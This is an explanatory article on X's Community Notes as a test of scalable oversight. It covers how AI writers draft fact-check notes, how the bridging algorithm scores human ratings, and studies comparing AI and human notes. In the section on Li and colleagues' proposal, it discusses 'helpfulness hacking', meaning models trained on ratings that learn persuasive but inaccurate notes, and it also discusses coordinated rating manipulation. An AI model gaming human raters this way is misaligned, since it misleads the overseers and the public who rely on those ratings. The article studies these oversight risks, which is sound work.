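# AI-written fact-checks rated by human panels as a test of scalable oversight

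## How AI-written notes and human ratings work together

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers add short, sourced notes to posts they consider misleading. One contributor proposes a note and others rate it. X shows the note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI note writers have also proposed notes. These are automated accounts that use large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to research a post and draft a note. They cannot rate notes, so human raters still decide which ones the public sees.

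AI accounts soon wrote a large share of the notes those raters approved. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the publicly displayed notes in June 2026. Volunteers therefore judge a large volume of AI research every day, often on disputed questions that they cannot easily check. AI safety researchers study such situations under the name "scalable oversight".

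### From Birdwatch to AI writers

The idea for the programme dates from the end of 2019, when social media companies relied on their own staff or professional news organisations to judge which posts were misleading. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recalled that these checks often took days and covered few posts. Many users also did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading.

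Twitter opened a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, with 500 participants on the first day. Their notes appeared only on a separate site, and a note needed 84% "helpful" ratings to count as valid. Under a fixed majority rule, a large enough partisan group can get any note approved. The team later adopted the bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes approved by raters who usually disagree with each other. Twitter began showing notes more widely in late 2022. The interview dates this to October in the United States and December in the rest of the world, while *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, dates both the new name and the display of notes beneath posts to November.

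On 1 July 2025 X announced an interface that let outside software fetch posts and propose notes. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) quoted the announcement's slogan, "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025) reported that developers' programs first had to write practice notes out of public view. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the admission process by June 2026, 32 had submitted at least one note to raters, and 19 of those were still active.

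In early 2026, X began testing "collaborative notes", in which a human contributor requests a note, an AI system drafts it, and other contributors help refine the text (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*). X marks these notes separately in its public data, so researchers can tell them apart from notes that an AI account proposed by itself.

### The life of a note

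A reader who doubts a post on X can open its menu and request a note. Once enough readers have done so, some human contributors with good records, whom X calls top writers, see an alert below the post (*Request a Note*, 2025). AI writers receive requested posts through feeds, which also include posts with weaker signs of doubt, such as a reply asking X's chatbot whether the post is true. More requests are a surer sign that people want a note, but they take time to accumulate. In June 2026, the median post was ten hours old in the feed with the strongest demand and three hours old in the broadest feed.

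*World's First AI Community Note* (nathanpmyoung, 2025) describes how Nathan Young's program, which wrote the first AI note that raters approved, researches and drafts notes. The program sends the post to Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a language model that searches the web and returns a summary with citations. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, reads the post and the summary and either drafts a note or declines. Because language models often invent web addresses, the program then opens the link in the draft and has the model check that the page supports the note. Further filters discard drafts that answer a sarcastic post or mostly agree with the post they are meant to correct.

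Another filter discards drafts claiming that something did not happen. The program tended to make such claims after seeing only a small sample of the evidence. Its instructions use the Trump rumour to show what to write instead. The bad example declares the rumour false, while the good example reads: "Trump was seen golfing on August 29, 2025, according to Reuters." The good example states only what its source supports and lets the reader draw the conclusion. It also fits X's format, which allows 280 characters and requires a source link.

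Some AI writers work under human supervision. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several voting cycles, built one for the 2026 US midterm elections and approves each draft before it goes to raters. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) also describes a basic limit on the bot's research. State and local government websites and social platforms often block automated visitors. An election official may already have explained an incident on Facebook, where anyone can read the explanation, but the bot has to wait for a journalist to repeat it elsewhere.

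After submission, the note joins the same pool as human proposals. X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit based on how raters received its earlier ones. Purple text on the rating form labels the note as AI-generated. Only contributors to the programme can see the note at this stage, but proposed notes can leak. In October 2025, one wrongly stated that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

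Each rater marks the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add tags that give a reason, such as incorrect information or biased language. The bridging algorithm combines the ratings with each rater's past record and gives the note one of three statuses:

- A shown note has the status "Currently Rated Helpful" (CRH). Raters with different viewpoints agreed that it was helpful, and everyone on X sees it under the post. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to get there.
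- A rejected note has the status "Currently Rated Not Helpful" (CRNH). The raters' verdict was negative, typically because the note was inaccurate, had poor sources or answered a post that needed no correction. Five ratings can be enough.
- An undecided note has the status "Needs More Ratings" (NMR). Either too few people rated it, or the raters did not agree across viewpoints.

Most notes end up undecided. The share was 88% in October 2026 and had barely changed in three years, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*, a newsletter item written with the news site Indicator. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had little chance of reaching the public whatever their quality. Others had plenty of ratings, but only from one side. R Street Institute describes a filter that keeps a note undecided when its early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even if most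 are favourable, in case raters from the other side come to support it. Undecided status is therefore weak evidence that a note was bad.

### Similar programmes elsewhere

YouTube added a programme of this kind in 2024, and Meta and TikTok followed (Poynter, 2025). TikTok's version, Footnotes, opened to all US users after a three-month test. Indicator's *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to* describes a similar rule, under which a note needs approval from people with a diverse record of opinions. Meta runs its programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States, where it has ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers, and has begun tests in 16 Latin American countries. Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed the programme's performance in the 2026 midterms and found that its notes caught politicians but were not always fact checks. X is the only one of the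 four companies known to allow AI writers. Meta's *Community Notes* rules, updated in September 2026, open the programme to adults with established accounts and do not mention automated contributors.

### The resemblance to scalable oversight

Developers commonly train language models by having people compare or grade a model's answers, then pushing the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. This works while the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. If the work becomes too long or specialised for them to check, training starts to reward answers that merely look right. Scalable oversight is the search for ways for people to reliably judge AI work that they could not easily produce or fully check themselves.

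Community Notes puts volunteers in roughly the position that scalable oversight is concerned with, where people judge AI work they could not have done themselves. According to DiResta's reading of X's figures, the six accounts that run on the Community Writer generated about 240,000 drafts in June 2026, and about 3,600 of them were eventually shown as notes. The program's own filters removed most of the rest before any rater saw them, but no group of volunteers could have researched that many posts in a month. An AI writer can also search more widely for each note than a volunteer is likely to before rating it. The volunteers still make the final decision on whether a note is shown. Baxter and colleagues said in 2024 that X had no button to promote or demote a note and had never changed the status of an individual one.

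The AI writer's advantage is uneven, however. Human contributors do well on breaking news and niche subjects, and they can better predict how readers will understand a post. They can also sometimes read a source that the AI cannot open, as with the election official on Facebook. On such posts, the human raters may know more than the AI.

The comparison is also imperfect because the judges differ. In a typical oversight experiment, researchers assign the questions, pay the participants and know the right answers. Raters on X are unpaid and choose what to rate, so an accurate note on an obscure post may get no ratings. Any ratings it does get come from people who happened to see it and cared enough to respond, and there is no answer key to check those ratings against.

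The ratings also measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, and a true note can be unhelpful if it is beside the point or puts readers off. X's team chose this deliberately and avoids the phrase "fact check". Keith Coleman, who leads the product, argued in the interview that a correct note may do harm if it fails to inform people, because readers who find it unfair will trust the whole system less. His colleague Jay Baxter argued that the ratings still favor accuracy, because politically divided people tend to agree that a note is helpful only if it is also very accurate.

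Baxter's claim is about the notes that pass, so accurate notes could still fail. DiResta gives a case from the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, where influencers alleged that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The governor of California, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the story. Both human and AI writers proposed corrections, but none passed the rating process. The case is good evidence that the panel can withhold a well-supported note on a partisan subject, but it doesn't show how often the panel approves a false one. Approving false notes is the more serious error for AI oversight, because those notes reach the public with the raters' endorsement.

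### The proposal to let models write and people rate

Li, De and colleagues (2025) made the case for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. The paper, by researchers at four universities and X, appeared in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in the same month that X admitted its first AI writer. They proposed that people and language models submit notes to a single pool, and that only people rate them. Their central premise is that readers' trust in Community Notes depends on who rates the notes, not on who drafts them. If that is right, a platform can automate the slow work of choosing posts, finding sources and writing the text without losing the public's trust.

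The researchers expected AI to write notes faster and in far greater numbers, including on minor claims that volunteers don't get round to. They also wanted to train the models on raters' feedback, a method they named reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Their paper is an argument and a research plan, with no experiment. Three of its authors worked on the programme at X, but the paper is frank about four risks.

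The most serious risk for oversight is that models will learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". Training a model on human ratings is meant to improve its notes, but the model learns whatever earns high ratings. Unless helpfulness ratings match accuracy perfectly, it will learn some ways to sound persuasive that don't make the notes more accurate. Li and colleagues expect the danger to grow as models improve, because a capable model can assemble solid-looking evidence for almost any claim.

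Another risk is that human writers lose motivation. If AI accounts quickly produce well-researched notes, volunteers may feel they are no longer needed, and some may stop both writing and rating. The paper also warns that models may converge on bland, inoffensive wording and crowd out more expressive or nuanced notes. The last risk is that models propose more notes than volunteers have time to rate, which could spread the ratings too thinly for important notes to get a decision.

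These risks can make each other worse. A rater with twice as many notes has less time to open the sources, and so is more likely to miss a polished error. If discouraged volunteers leave, those who remain have more to rate. The paper suggests several remedies, including reusing approved notes on near-identical posts and giving raters AI tools that help them find flaws in a note. It uses the term scalable oversight for this kind of AI assistance to human judges. The basic arrangement on X, in which volunteers read and rate notes, does not depend on such assistance.

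The four risks don't include deliberate manipulation, although the paper's research plan calls for checking that each rater is a distinct, real person and for limiting coordinated rating. With manipulation added, the arrangement depends on the answers to four questions. Are notes that raters approve more likely to be true than notes they reject? Do raters accept AI notes more often than their accuracy warrants, especially when the notes are wrong? Can organised groups, or writers who learn what raters like, manipulate the ratings? Can volunteers keep up with writers whose output has no natural limit?

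## What the scoring rule measures

Whether approved notes are more likely to be true depends partly on what X counts as approval. The core of the bridging algorithm works from ratings alone, without the note's text or its sources. It estimates how much of a note's support remains after raters' viewpoints and general leniency have explained as much as they can. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula during the pilot, and X still uses it:

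> predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

### How the model turns ratings into a score

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The global average is how readily raters as a whole approve notes, and leniency is how far one rater differs from that average. Someone who approves almost everything has high leniency, so their approval is weak evidence about any particular note.

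The viewpoint factors place raters and notes on a single line of disagreement. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor is positive if they are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The helpfulness score accounts for what the other terms leave unexplained, so a note gets a high score when people rate it better than their habits and viewpoints would suggest.

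X infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without asking about their politics. The software starts with rough values for every rater and note and uses them to predict each rating. It then adjusts the values to reduce the squared differences between predicted and real ratings, repeating this until further changes barely help. People who tend to approve the same notes end up with similar viewpoint factors. In practice, negative factors correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones to right-leaning patterns, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The calculation covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), and X repeats it every hour.

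Online shops and streaming services use similar models to find items that suit a particular customer. Community Notes ignores the personal part of the prediction and keeps the note's own term, so each note has one score for everybody. The core model approves a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. The original version rejected notes that scored −0.08 or lower and left those in between undecided. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same two cut-offs.

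### A worked example

Suppose the global average is 0.3, no rater is especially lenient or strict, and raters fall into two camps with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. This example leaves out the penalty terms for now.

A note receives 20 ratings. All 18 raters in the first camp approve it and both raters in the other camp refuse. The model can match these ratings exactly if two equations hold:

- First camp: 0.3 + helpfulness score + note's viewpoint factor = 1
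- Other camp: 0.3 + helpfulness score − note's viewpoint factor = 0

Adding the equations gives a helpfulness score of 0.2, and subtracting them gives a viewpoint factor of 0.5. The note fails even though it has 90% support.

If 8 of 10 raters in each camp approve a note, its average rating is 0.8 on both sides. Its viewpoint factor is therefore zero and its helpfulness score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is enough to pass.

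In this simplified setting, the score is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.3. The size of each camp doesn't matter, so a note gains nothing from extra supporters in a camp that already approves it unanimously. "Agreement" can also be fairly loose. A score of 0.40 requires an average approval rate of 70%, which a note can reach with approval from 100% of one camp and a 40% minority of the other.

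The 0.3 is a round number for the example. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a global average of 0.17 from running X's algorithm on X's full public data. At that value, an average approval of 57% would be enough before any penalty. X applies further checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over not-helpful ratings.

### The penalty on notes with few ratings

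Without a penalty, a note could get a very high score from one or two enthusiastic ratings. The fitting procedure therefore penalizes each value in proportion to its square. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty's weight at 0.15 for the global average, leniency and helpfulness scores, and at 0.03 for viewpoint factors. Because the weight for viewpoint is one-fifth as large, the procedure uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as possible before it raises a note's score. The designers chose the heavier weight because they thought showing a poor note was worse than missing a good one.

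Published accounts disagree about how strongly the penalty affects notes with few ratings. Laprevotte's version starts by subtracting from each rating the parts that the global average, leniency and viewpoint explain. If *r* is the average of what remains and *k* is the number of ratings, then:

> helpfulness score = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

The penalty acts like about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing to the score. That number (8.97) is 0.15 times the average number of ratings per note, which is about 60.

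*Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes a much weaker penalty. According to the paper, X's code adds up the squared errors and applies a fixed penalty of 0.15 to each note. This is equivalent to replacing 8.97 with 0.15 in the formula, so a note with 20 ratings would lose less than 1% of its score. The equation in the 2022 paper doesn't settle whether the penalty applies once per note or once per rating.

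Laprevotte's version fits the system's behaviour better. Li and Bakker describe a fixed pull towards zero that a few ratings cannot overcome, but a single rating would overcome most of a penalty of 0.15. Notes also generally need at least ten ratings to be shown. With Laprevotte's penalty and a global average of 0.17, even a note that everyone approves needs nine ratings.

Applied to the worked example, and holding the other values fixed, the stronger penalty changes the result:

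| Approvals | Overall support | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 18 in one camp, 0 of 2 in the other | 90% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 8 of 10 in each camp | 80% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 9 of 10 in each camp | 90% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 16 of 20 in each camp | 80% | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The note with 80% support in both camps now fails at 20 ratings and passes at 40, although its level of support is the same. Whether a note passes therefore depends on both how favourably people rate it and how many people rate it. Laprevotte points out that an extra favourable rating from the note's own side can even lower its score, because the model may count it as further evidence of the note's viewpoint.

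The penalty affects many real notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every condition of the core model except the score threshold. About a third (33.7%) would eventually pass if they kept receiving similar ratings. But among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third.

Some of these notes appear to be about as good as ones that X shows. Laprevotte tested an alternative rule that approves a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already shown. The rule would have added 35,945 notes between November 2025 and August 2026. X sometimes asks contributors to rate notes picked at random, which reduces the bias from people choosing what to rate. Among these ratings, 85.8% of those for the added notes were favourable, compared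 with 86.5% of those for notes that only X's own system approved. The ratings measure helpfulness, so they don't show how many of the added notes were accurate.

Loosening the requirement also makes manipulation easier. In Laprevotte's tests, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted approved if X added the new rule, compared with 4.0% under the current system.

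The core formula is a good guide to what X rewards, but it doesn't determine every decision because X has added other steps around it. Since November 2025, a second scorer has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them. X also holds every qualifying note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model, only 59% of the notes X had shown met both the score and the viewpoint conditions. The other 41% are explained partly by the other scorers and partly by the reconstruction itself, which matches X's results only moderately well.

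### The argument from agreement to accuracy

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes a high score as a sign that diverse raters perceive a note as helpful. Inferring that the note is also accurate requires a further argument. Baxter gives a short version of it when he claims that divided raters tend to agree only on accurate notes.

Partisans have a motive to approve a false note that helps their own side, and the other side has a motive to catch it. When both sides approve a note, partisanship is no longer a good explanation, and accuracy is an obvious alternative. But approval from both sides is reliable evidence of accuracy only if raters check the note or already know the subject, the two sides make different mistakes, and the disagreement that would expose an error falls along the divide that the algorithm measures.

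#### Raters who check

The formula treats a rater who opened the source the same as one who only glanced at the note. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

X filters out some raters before calculating final scores. In the 2022 version, at least 66% of a rater's early ratings had to match the notes' provisional outcomes, and Truong and colleagues describe a similar two-thirds requirement in the code they used from June 2025. This filter removes people who often disagree with the panel's verdict. It can't identify people who are wrong when the panel is also wrong. Someone who predicts the verdict well without opening any sources will also pass.

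#### Different mistakes

A hypothetical example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose half of all proposed notes are true, and each side approves 80% of the true notes and 20% of the false ones. Then 80% of the notes that a given side approves are true.

If the two sides make their mistakes independently, both approve 64% of the true notes but only 4% of the false ones. About 94% of the notes that both approve are true, so the second side's approval adds a lot. But if both sides approve the same false notes, they still agree on 64% of the true notes but now also on 20% of the false ones. The share of true notes drops to 76%, which is worse than relying on one side alone, because requiring agreement removes some true notes and no false ones.

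#### Disagreement along the measured line

The algorithm has one viewpoint factor per rater, so it can correct for only one main division among raters. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor, but the typical prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. It was therefore reasonable to leave the second factor out of a small pilot with about 7,000 usable notes. The result is weaker evidence against using one in today's programme, and a division that matters little across all notes could still matter a lot on one subject. Truong and colleagues mention race, gender, age and socioeconomic status as other possible sources of bias.

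If 16 investors approve a note defending a popular investment scheme and four sceptics do not, and each group is split evenly between left and right, the note has the support of 8 out of 10 raters in each political camp. It gets the same score as the balanced note in the worked example. The model counts the investors' approval as agreement across viewpoints, even though they share an interest in the answer.

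X partly addresses this with topic models, which run the same calculation on notes about a single subject. Software first sorts posts into topics, though some remain unassigned, according to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the programme's technical guide. Within a topic, the main line of disagreement may differ from the usual left-right one. But each topic model still finds only one line of disagreement, so it can correct for the division between investors and sceptics only if that is the one it finds.

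### Three hard cases

#### A falsehood that both sides find plausible

A note might "correct" a quotation by attributing it to the wrong famous author, because most people have heard the wrong attribution. Raters on the left and right make the same mistake, so the condition that their mistakes differ is not met. The viewpoint factor also has no disagreement to capture, so the model gives the note a high score for its broad support.

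Protection against poorly supported notes then depends on people checking them. Wojcik and colleagues warned from the start that notes without a strong factual basis may appeal to people through ideas they take for granted. Baxter, interviewed alongside colleagues, said that when everyone agrees on a topic, people will find a note helpful even if its source is not quite as good. He thought the algorithm worked almost better on polarising topics. If he is right, the panel is least careful when nobody on it has a motive to object.

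X has one safeguard that deals with accuracy more directly. Raters can tag a note as incorrect, and the software estimates how likely each rater was to do so. According to the technical guide, if the tag is surprisingly common among raters who seemed unlikely to use it, the note needs a higher score, and a strong enough signal blocks it. This can let an informed minority stop a popular note that is wrong, but only if some raters notice the error.

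#### A technical claim that nobody checks

A note about a drug interaction or a flaw in encryption software may cite a paper that few raters could understand. Raters are likely to judge the note by its tone, how authoritative its source seems and how specific it sounds. People on the left and right can both rely on these signs, so a polished error may mislead them in the same way. The useful disagreement is between people who know the subject and people who don't, which comparing left and right doesn't capture.

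Weighting all raters equally makes this worse. If each camp of ten includes one specialist who rejects the note, the note still has 90% support on both sides and passes with a score of 0.41. The specialists' best chance of stopping it is to tag it "incorrect", but two tags may not be enough.

The helpfulness hacking that Li and colleagues warn of would be especially hard to catch here. The AI tools they propose for raters include a debate in which one system looks for misused sources and counter-evidence while another defends the note. This would address the lack of checking if the first system found the error and raters could follow its objection.

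#### A true correction that one side rejects

Here the note fails even though all three conditions may hold well enough. Suppose raters on one side check the source and approve, while most raters on the other side refuse because the correction hurts their cause. The raters then disagree along the line the algorithm measures, so it withholds the note, as its designers intended. The corrections about the Los Angeles mayoral count fit this pattern, although their failure to pass doesn't by itself show how each side voted.

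The argument that agreement indicates accuracy applies only to notes that pass, so this failure does not weaken it. But the failure may affect which truths reach the public. In the interview, Baxter said even people who disagree on most things can often accept a note saying a video shows a bombing from two years earlier. His interviewer had noticed that the most polarised notes tended to be broader, such as a statement that the 2020 election was decided fairly. A panel can therefore be reliable about small, concrete facts and still fail to approve the broader corrections that readers need.

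### The defence from trust

Supporters of the system can accept much of this and still prefer it to a panel of experts. Coleman's argument that a correct note can do harm if readers find it unfair applies to expert verdicts too. Wojcik and colleagues cite survey research in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. A note supported by both sides may reach people whom an expert verdict would not.

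The 2022 paper offers evidence for part of this defence. In an April 2022 survey, the researchers randomly assigned Twitter users to see potentially misleading posts with or without notes that the algorithm had scored highly. Those who saw the notes were about 26% less likely to agree with a post's claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

An earlier wave, in December 2021, compared the bridging method with the pilot's old 84% rule. Notes chosen by the bridging method reduced agreement with the post by 41%, against 22% for the old rule. Republicans rated the bridging method's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those from the baseline methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. Even so, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

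These results support the claim that bridging works better than a simple supermajority. They don't show that it earns more trust than experts do, because the survey included no expert verdicts. The researchers described the effects as similar to those in large studies of journalistic fact-checks. Laprevotte's review of earlier research suggests that explanations also build trust. People trust notes more than plain misinformation warnings largely because notes explain what is wrong with a post. Expert fact-checks and persuasive but mistaken notes can offer explanations too.

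The evidence is weaker still on accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues called a note informative if people who saw it agreed less with the post. This is sensible when the post is false and the note is right. But if the post were true and the note wrong, the same drop in agreement would mean that the note had misled people, and it would still have counted as informative. Trust makes such an error more harmful, because readers who would normally doubt a claim from the other side have been told that both sides found the note helpful.

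## Direct comparisons of AI-written and human-written notes

The 2022 survey tested human-written notes. Since 2024, researchers have also asked people to judge both AI-written and human-written notes. In most of these studies, recruited readers compared the notes without knowing which came from an AI. In a field study by Li and Bakker, X's own raters judged notes labelled as AI-written during their usual rating. People favoured the AI notes in both settings, but by a much smaller margin on X.

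### Studies with recruited readers

In an early comparison, *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (Zhou, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reported that fact-checking experts gave its AI system's corrections an average of 8.1 out of 10, and highly rated Community Notes 6.3.

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) used AI to combine notes that people had already proposed. The paper suggested that some notes stay undecided because they are too one-sided to win broad approval, and others because they give only part of the context readers need. One post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. A human note said he had no authority to do so, and another mentioned his administration's plan to ban medical debt from credit reports. The combined "Supernote" included both points in neutral language and kept the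 links.

For each post, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes from different selections of the undecided notes. Software discarded candidates that used biased language, speculated or added links that weren't in the human notes. A scoring model then predicted how a random jury of raters would respond to each remaining candidate, and the system picked the one with the highest predicted score. This scoring model was a forerunner of the training on ratings that some AI writers now use.

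The researchers recruited 42 people, who gave 1,008 ratings of notes on 100 posts. The raters compared each Supernote with the best existing note on the post, without knowing which was which, and preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. The helpfulness scores calculated from these ratings were 0.32 for the Supernotes and 0.24 for the existing notes.

A follow-up test compared Supernotes with plain AI summaries that the scoring model had not selected. Participants rated the Supernotes as more helpful 61.5% of the time. Both drew on the same human notes, so the Supernotes' advantage came from selecting versions that raters were likely to favour, which may have been clearer but were not based on better research.

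The Supernotes experiment is weak evidence on whether AI can investigate a post as well as people can, because people had already done the research. In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested a system that does its own research. It reads the post and any undecided notes and lists what is missing, such as evidence for a claim or the name of a law. It then searches for those items and writes up what it finds. With web search turned off, it condenses its findings into a note, under instructions to use only the evidence it has gathered. One post accused Democrats of voting to publish child abuse images but didn't name the law. GitSearch identified it as the Epstein Files Transparency Act and found that the act explicitly prohibits releasing such material.

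Two evaluators with research experience and a working knowledge of US politics each judged four notes on each of 50 posts, including one from GitSearch and a human note that X's raters had approved. They preferred GitSearch's note to the human one in 69% of comparisons and gave it a higher average rating for helpfulness (3.87 against 3.36 on a five-point scale). The clearest difference was in whether the notes included the context readers needed, where GitSearch scored 0.87 out of 1 and the human notes 0.69. For factual accuracy, GitSearch scored 0.99 and the human notes 0.94, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. GitSearch's notes were longer on average, but length did not account for the preference.

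Since each post had a single evaluator, these results depend heavily on the judgement of two people. They also can't show whether readers on the left and right would agree. And GitSearch ran its searches later, when better evidence may have been available than the human writers had while the story was new.

In *Beyond the Crowd*, a study of health notes, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) limited the AI's search to the period available to the human writer so that the AI would not benefit from hindsight. Three annotators judged 100 pairs of notes and preferred the AI note in 62% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. However, X's raters had rejected half of the human notes in the sample, so the AI notes were compared with weaker human notes than in the GitSearch study.

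### AI judges in place of readers

Human evaluation is slow, so researchers often have another AI model do most of the judging. Singh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate notes for helpfulness and compared its ratings with people's on 300 notes. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.449, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

The AI judge also gave GitSearch and a simplified version of Supernotes similar scores for helpfulness, while the human evaluators preferred GitSearch in 81% of comparisons. The judge worked from a human-written reference note and could not search the web, so it may have undervalued good corrections that used different evidence.

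*Better with Experience* (2026) describes EvoNote, another system for health notes, and reports that an AI judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 91 of 100 comparisons between EvoNote's notes and human ones. That figure looks much better than the previous study's, but the annotators preferred EvoNote's note in 95 of the 100 comparisons, so a judge that always picked the AI note would have agreed with them more often. Neither study gives good grounds for replacing human raters with an AI judge.

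### The field study on X

Recruited readers may try to give the answers they think the researchers want, and they don't see notes while scrolling through a busy feed. Li and Bakker therefore ran their own AI note writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and analysed the ratings its notes received. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the study as *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*.

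The bot used xAI's Grok 4 Fast to search the web and X, with instructions to look for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The bot skipped 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.

The AI system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, although only 814 posts had both AI-written and human-written notes. The analysis covers 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Li and Bakker counted raters as left-leaning if their viewpoint factor was below −0.15 and right-leaning if it was above 0.15. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful" or "not helpful" in each group of raters.

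| Raters | AI notes, helpful | Human notes, helpful | AI notes, not helpful | Human notes, not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

AI notes did better in every group, but simple averages could mislead if lenient raters happened to see more of the AI notes. The researchers therefore fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which predicts each rating from whether an AI wrote the note and from the rater's viewpoint factor. The model also includes an adjustment for each rater, which accounts for general leniency, and one for each note, so that hundreds of ratings of one note don't count as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence about AI writing.

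The model includes the square of the viewpoint factor as well, so the AI advantage can shrink towards both political extremes. From the published estimates, the advantage for a rater with viewpoint factor *v* is:

> AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × *v* − 0.190 × *v*²

For a rater at the centre, where *v* is zero, the advantage is about 0.10 on the 0–1 scale, equivalent to one centrist rater in ten switching from "not helpful" to "helpful". The squared term reduces the advantage towards both extremes, and the other term makes it fall more steeply on the right. The advantage is still 0.10 at −0.5 but only 0.01 at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55, the formula predicts higher ratings for human notes.

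A fitted curve is less reliable at its ends, but a simpler version of the model that sorts raters into three groups gives similar results. In that version, the AI advantage is about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The claim that AI notes did better across the political spectrum holds for the simple averages, but the model shows almost no lead among right-leaning raters. The lack of a clear lead on the right limits how much the advantage helps AI notes under the bridging algorithm. In the earlier example with two equally weighted camps, a lead in one camp raises a note's score half as much as the same lead in both.

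The advantage among centrists is fairly robust. It ranged from 0.066 to 0.098 in three alternative versions of the model and was 0.096 when the researchers included only posts with both AI-written and human-written notes.

A more direct comparison uses the 10,345 people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of 21,978 such comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same rating. Raters scored the AI note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%. They therefore favored the AI note in 54.4% of the comparisons where the ratings differed, well below the 75% for Supernotes and 69% for GitSearch. The studies used different AI systems and human notes, and recruited readers did not see an AI label, but the gap still suggests that a large lead among recruited readers may not carry over to X.

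### Why X showed fewer of the AI notes

X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes, although the AI notes had better ratings, probably because the AI notes came later. AI writers have to wait for readers to signal doubt about a post, whereas a person can write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. Later notes have less time to collect ratings, and the AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes.

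The scoring rule penalizes notes with few ratings, so this delay lowers a note's score. Under Laprevotte's version of the formula, a note that would score 0.50 without the penalty gets 0.36 with 22 ratings and fails, but 0.43 with 51 ratings and passes.

Li and Bakker checked this explanation by comparing notes that an AI and a person had written within an hour of each other on the same post. In this small sample of 190 AI notes and 215 human notes, the two groups had similar numbers of ratings (medians of 54 and 57), and X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. Among all notes with at least ten ratings, X showed a slightly larger share of the human notes (20.9%) than of the AI notes (18.7%). Among those with at least 30 ratings, the shares were 27.0% for humans and 27.9% for AI, a difference that chance could explain.

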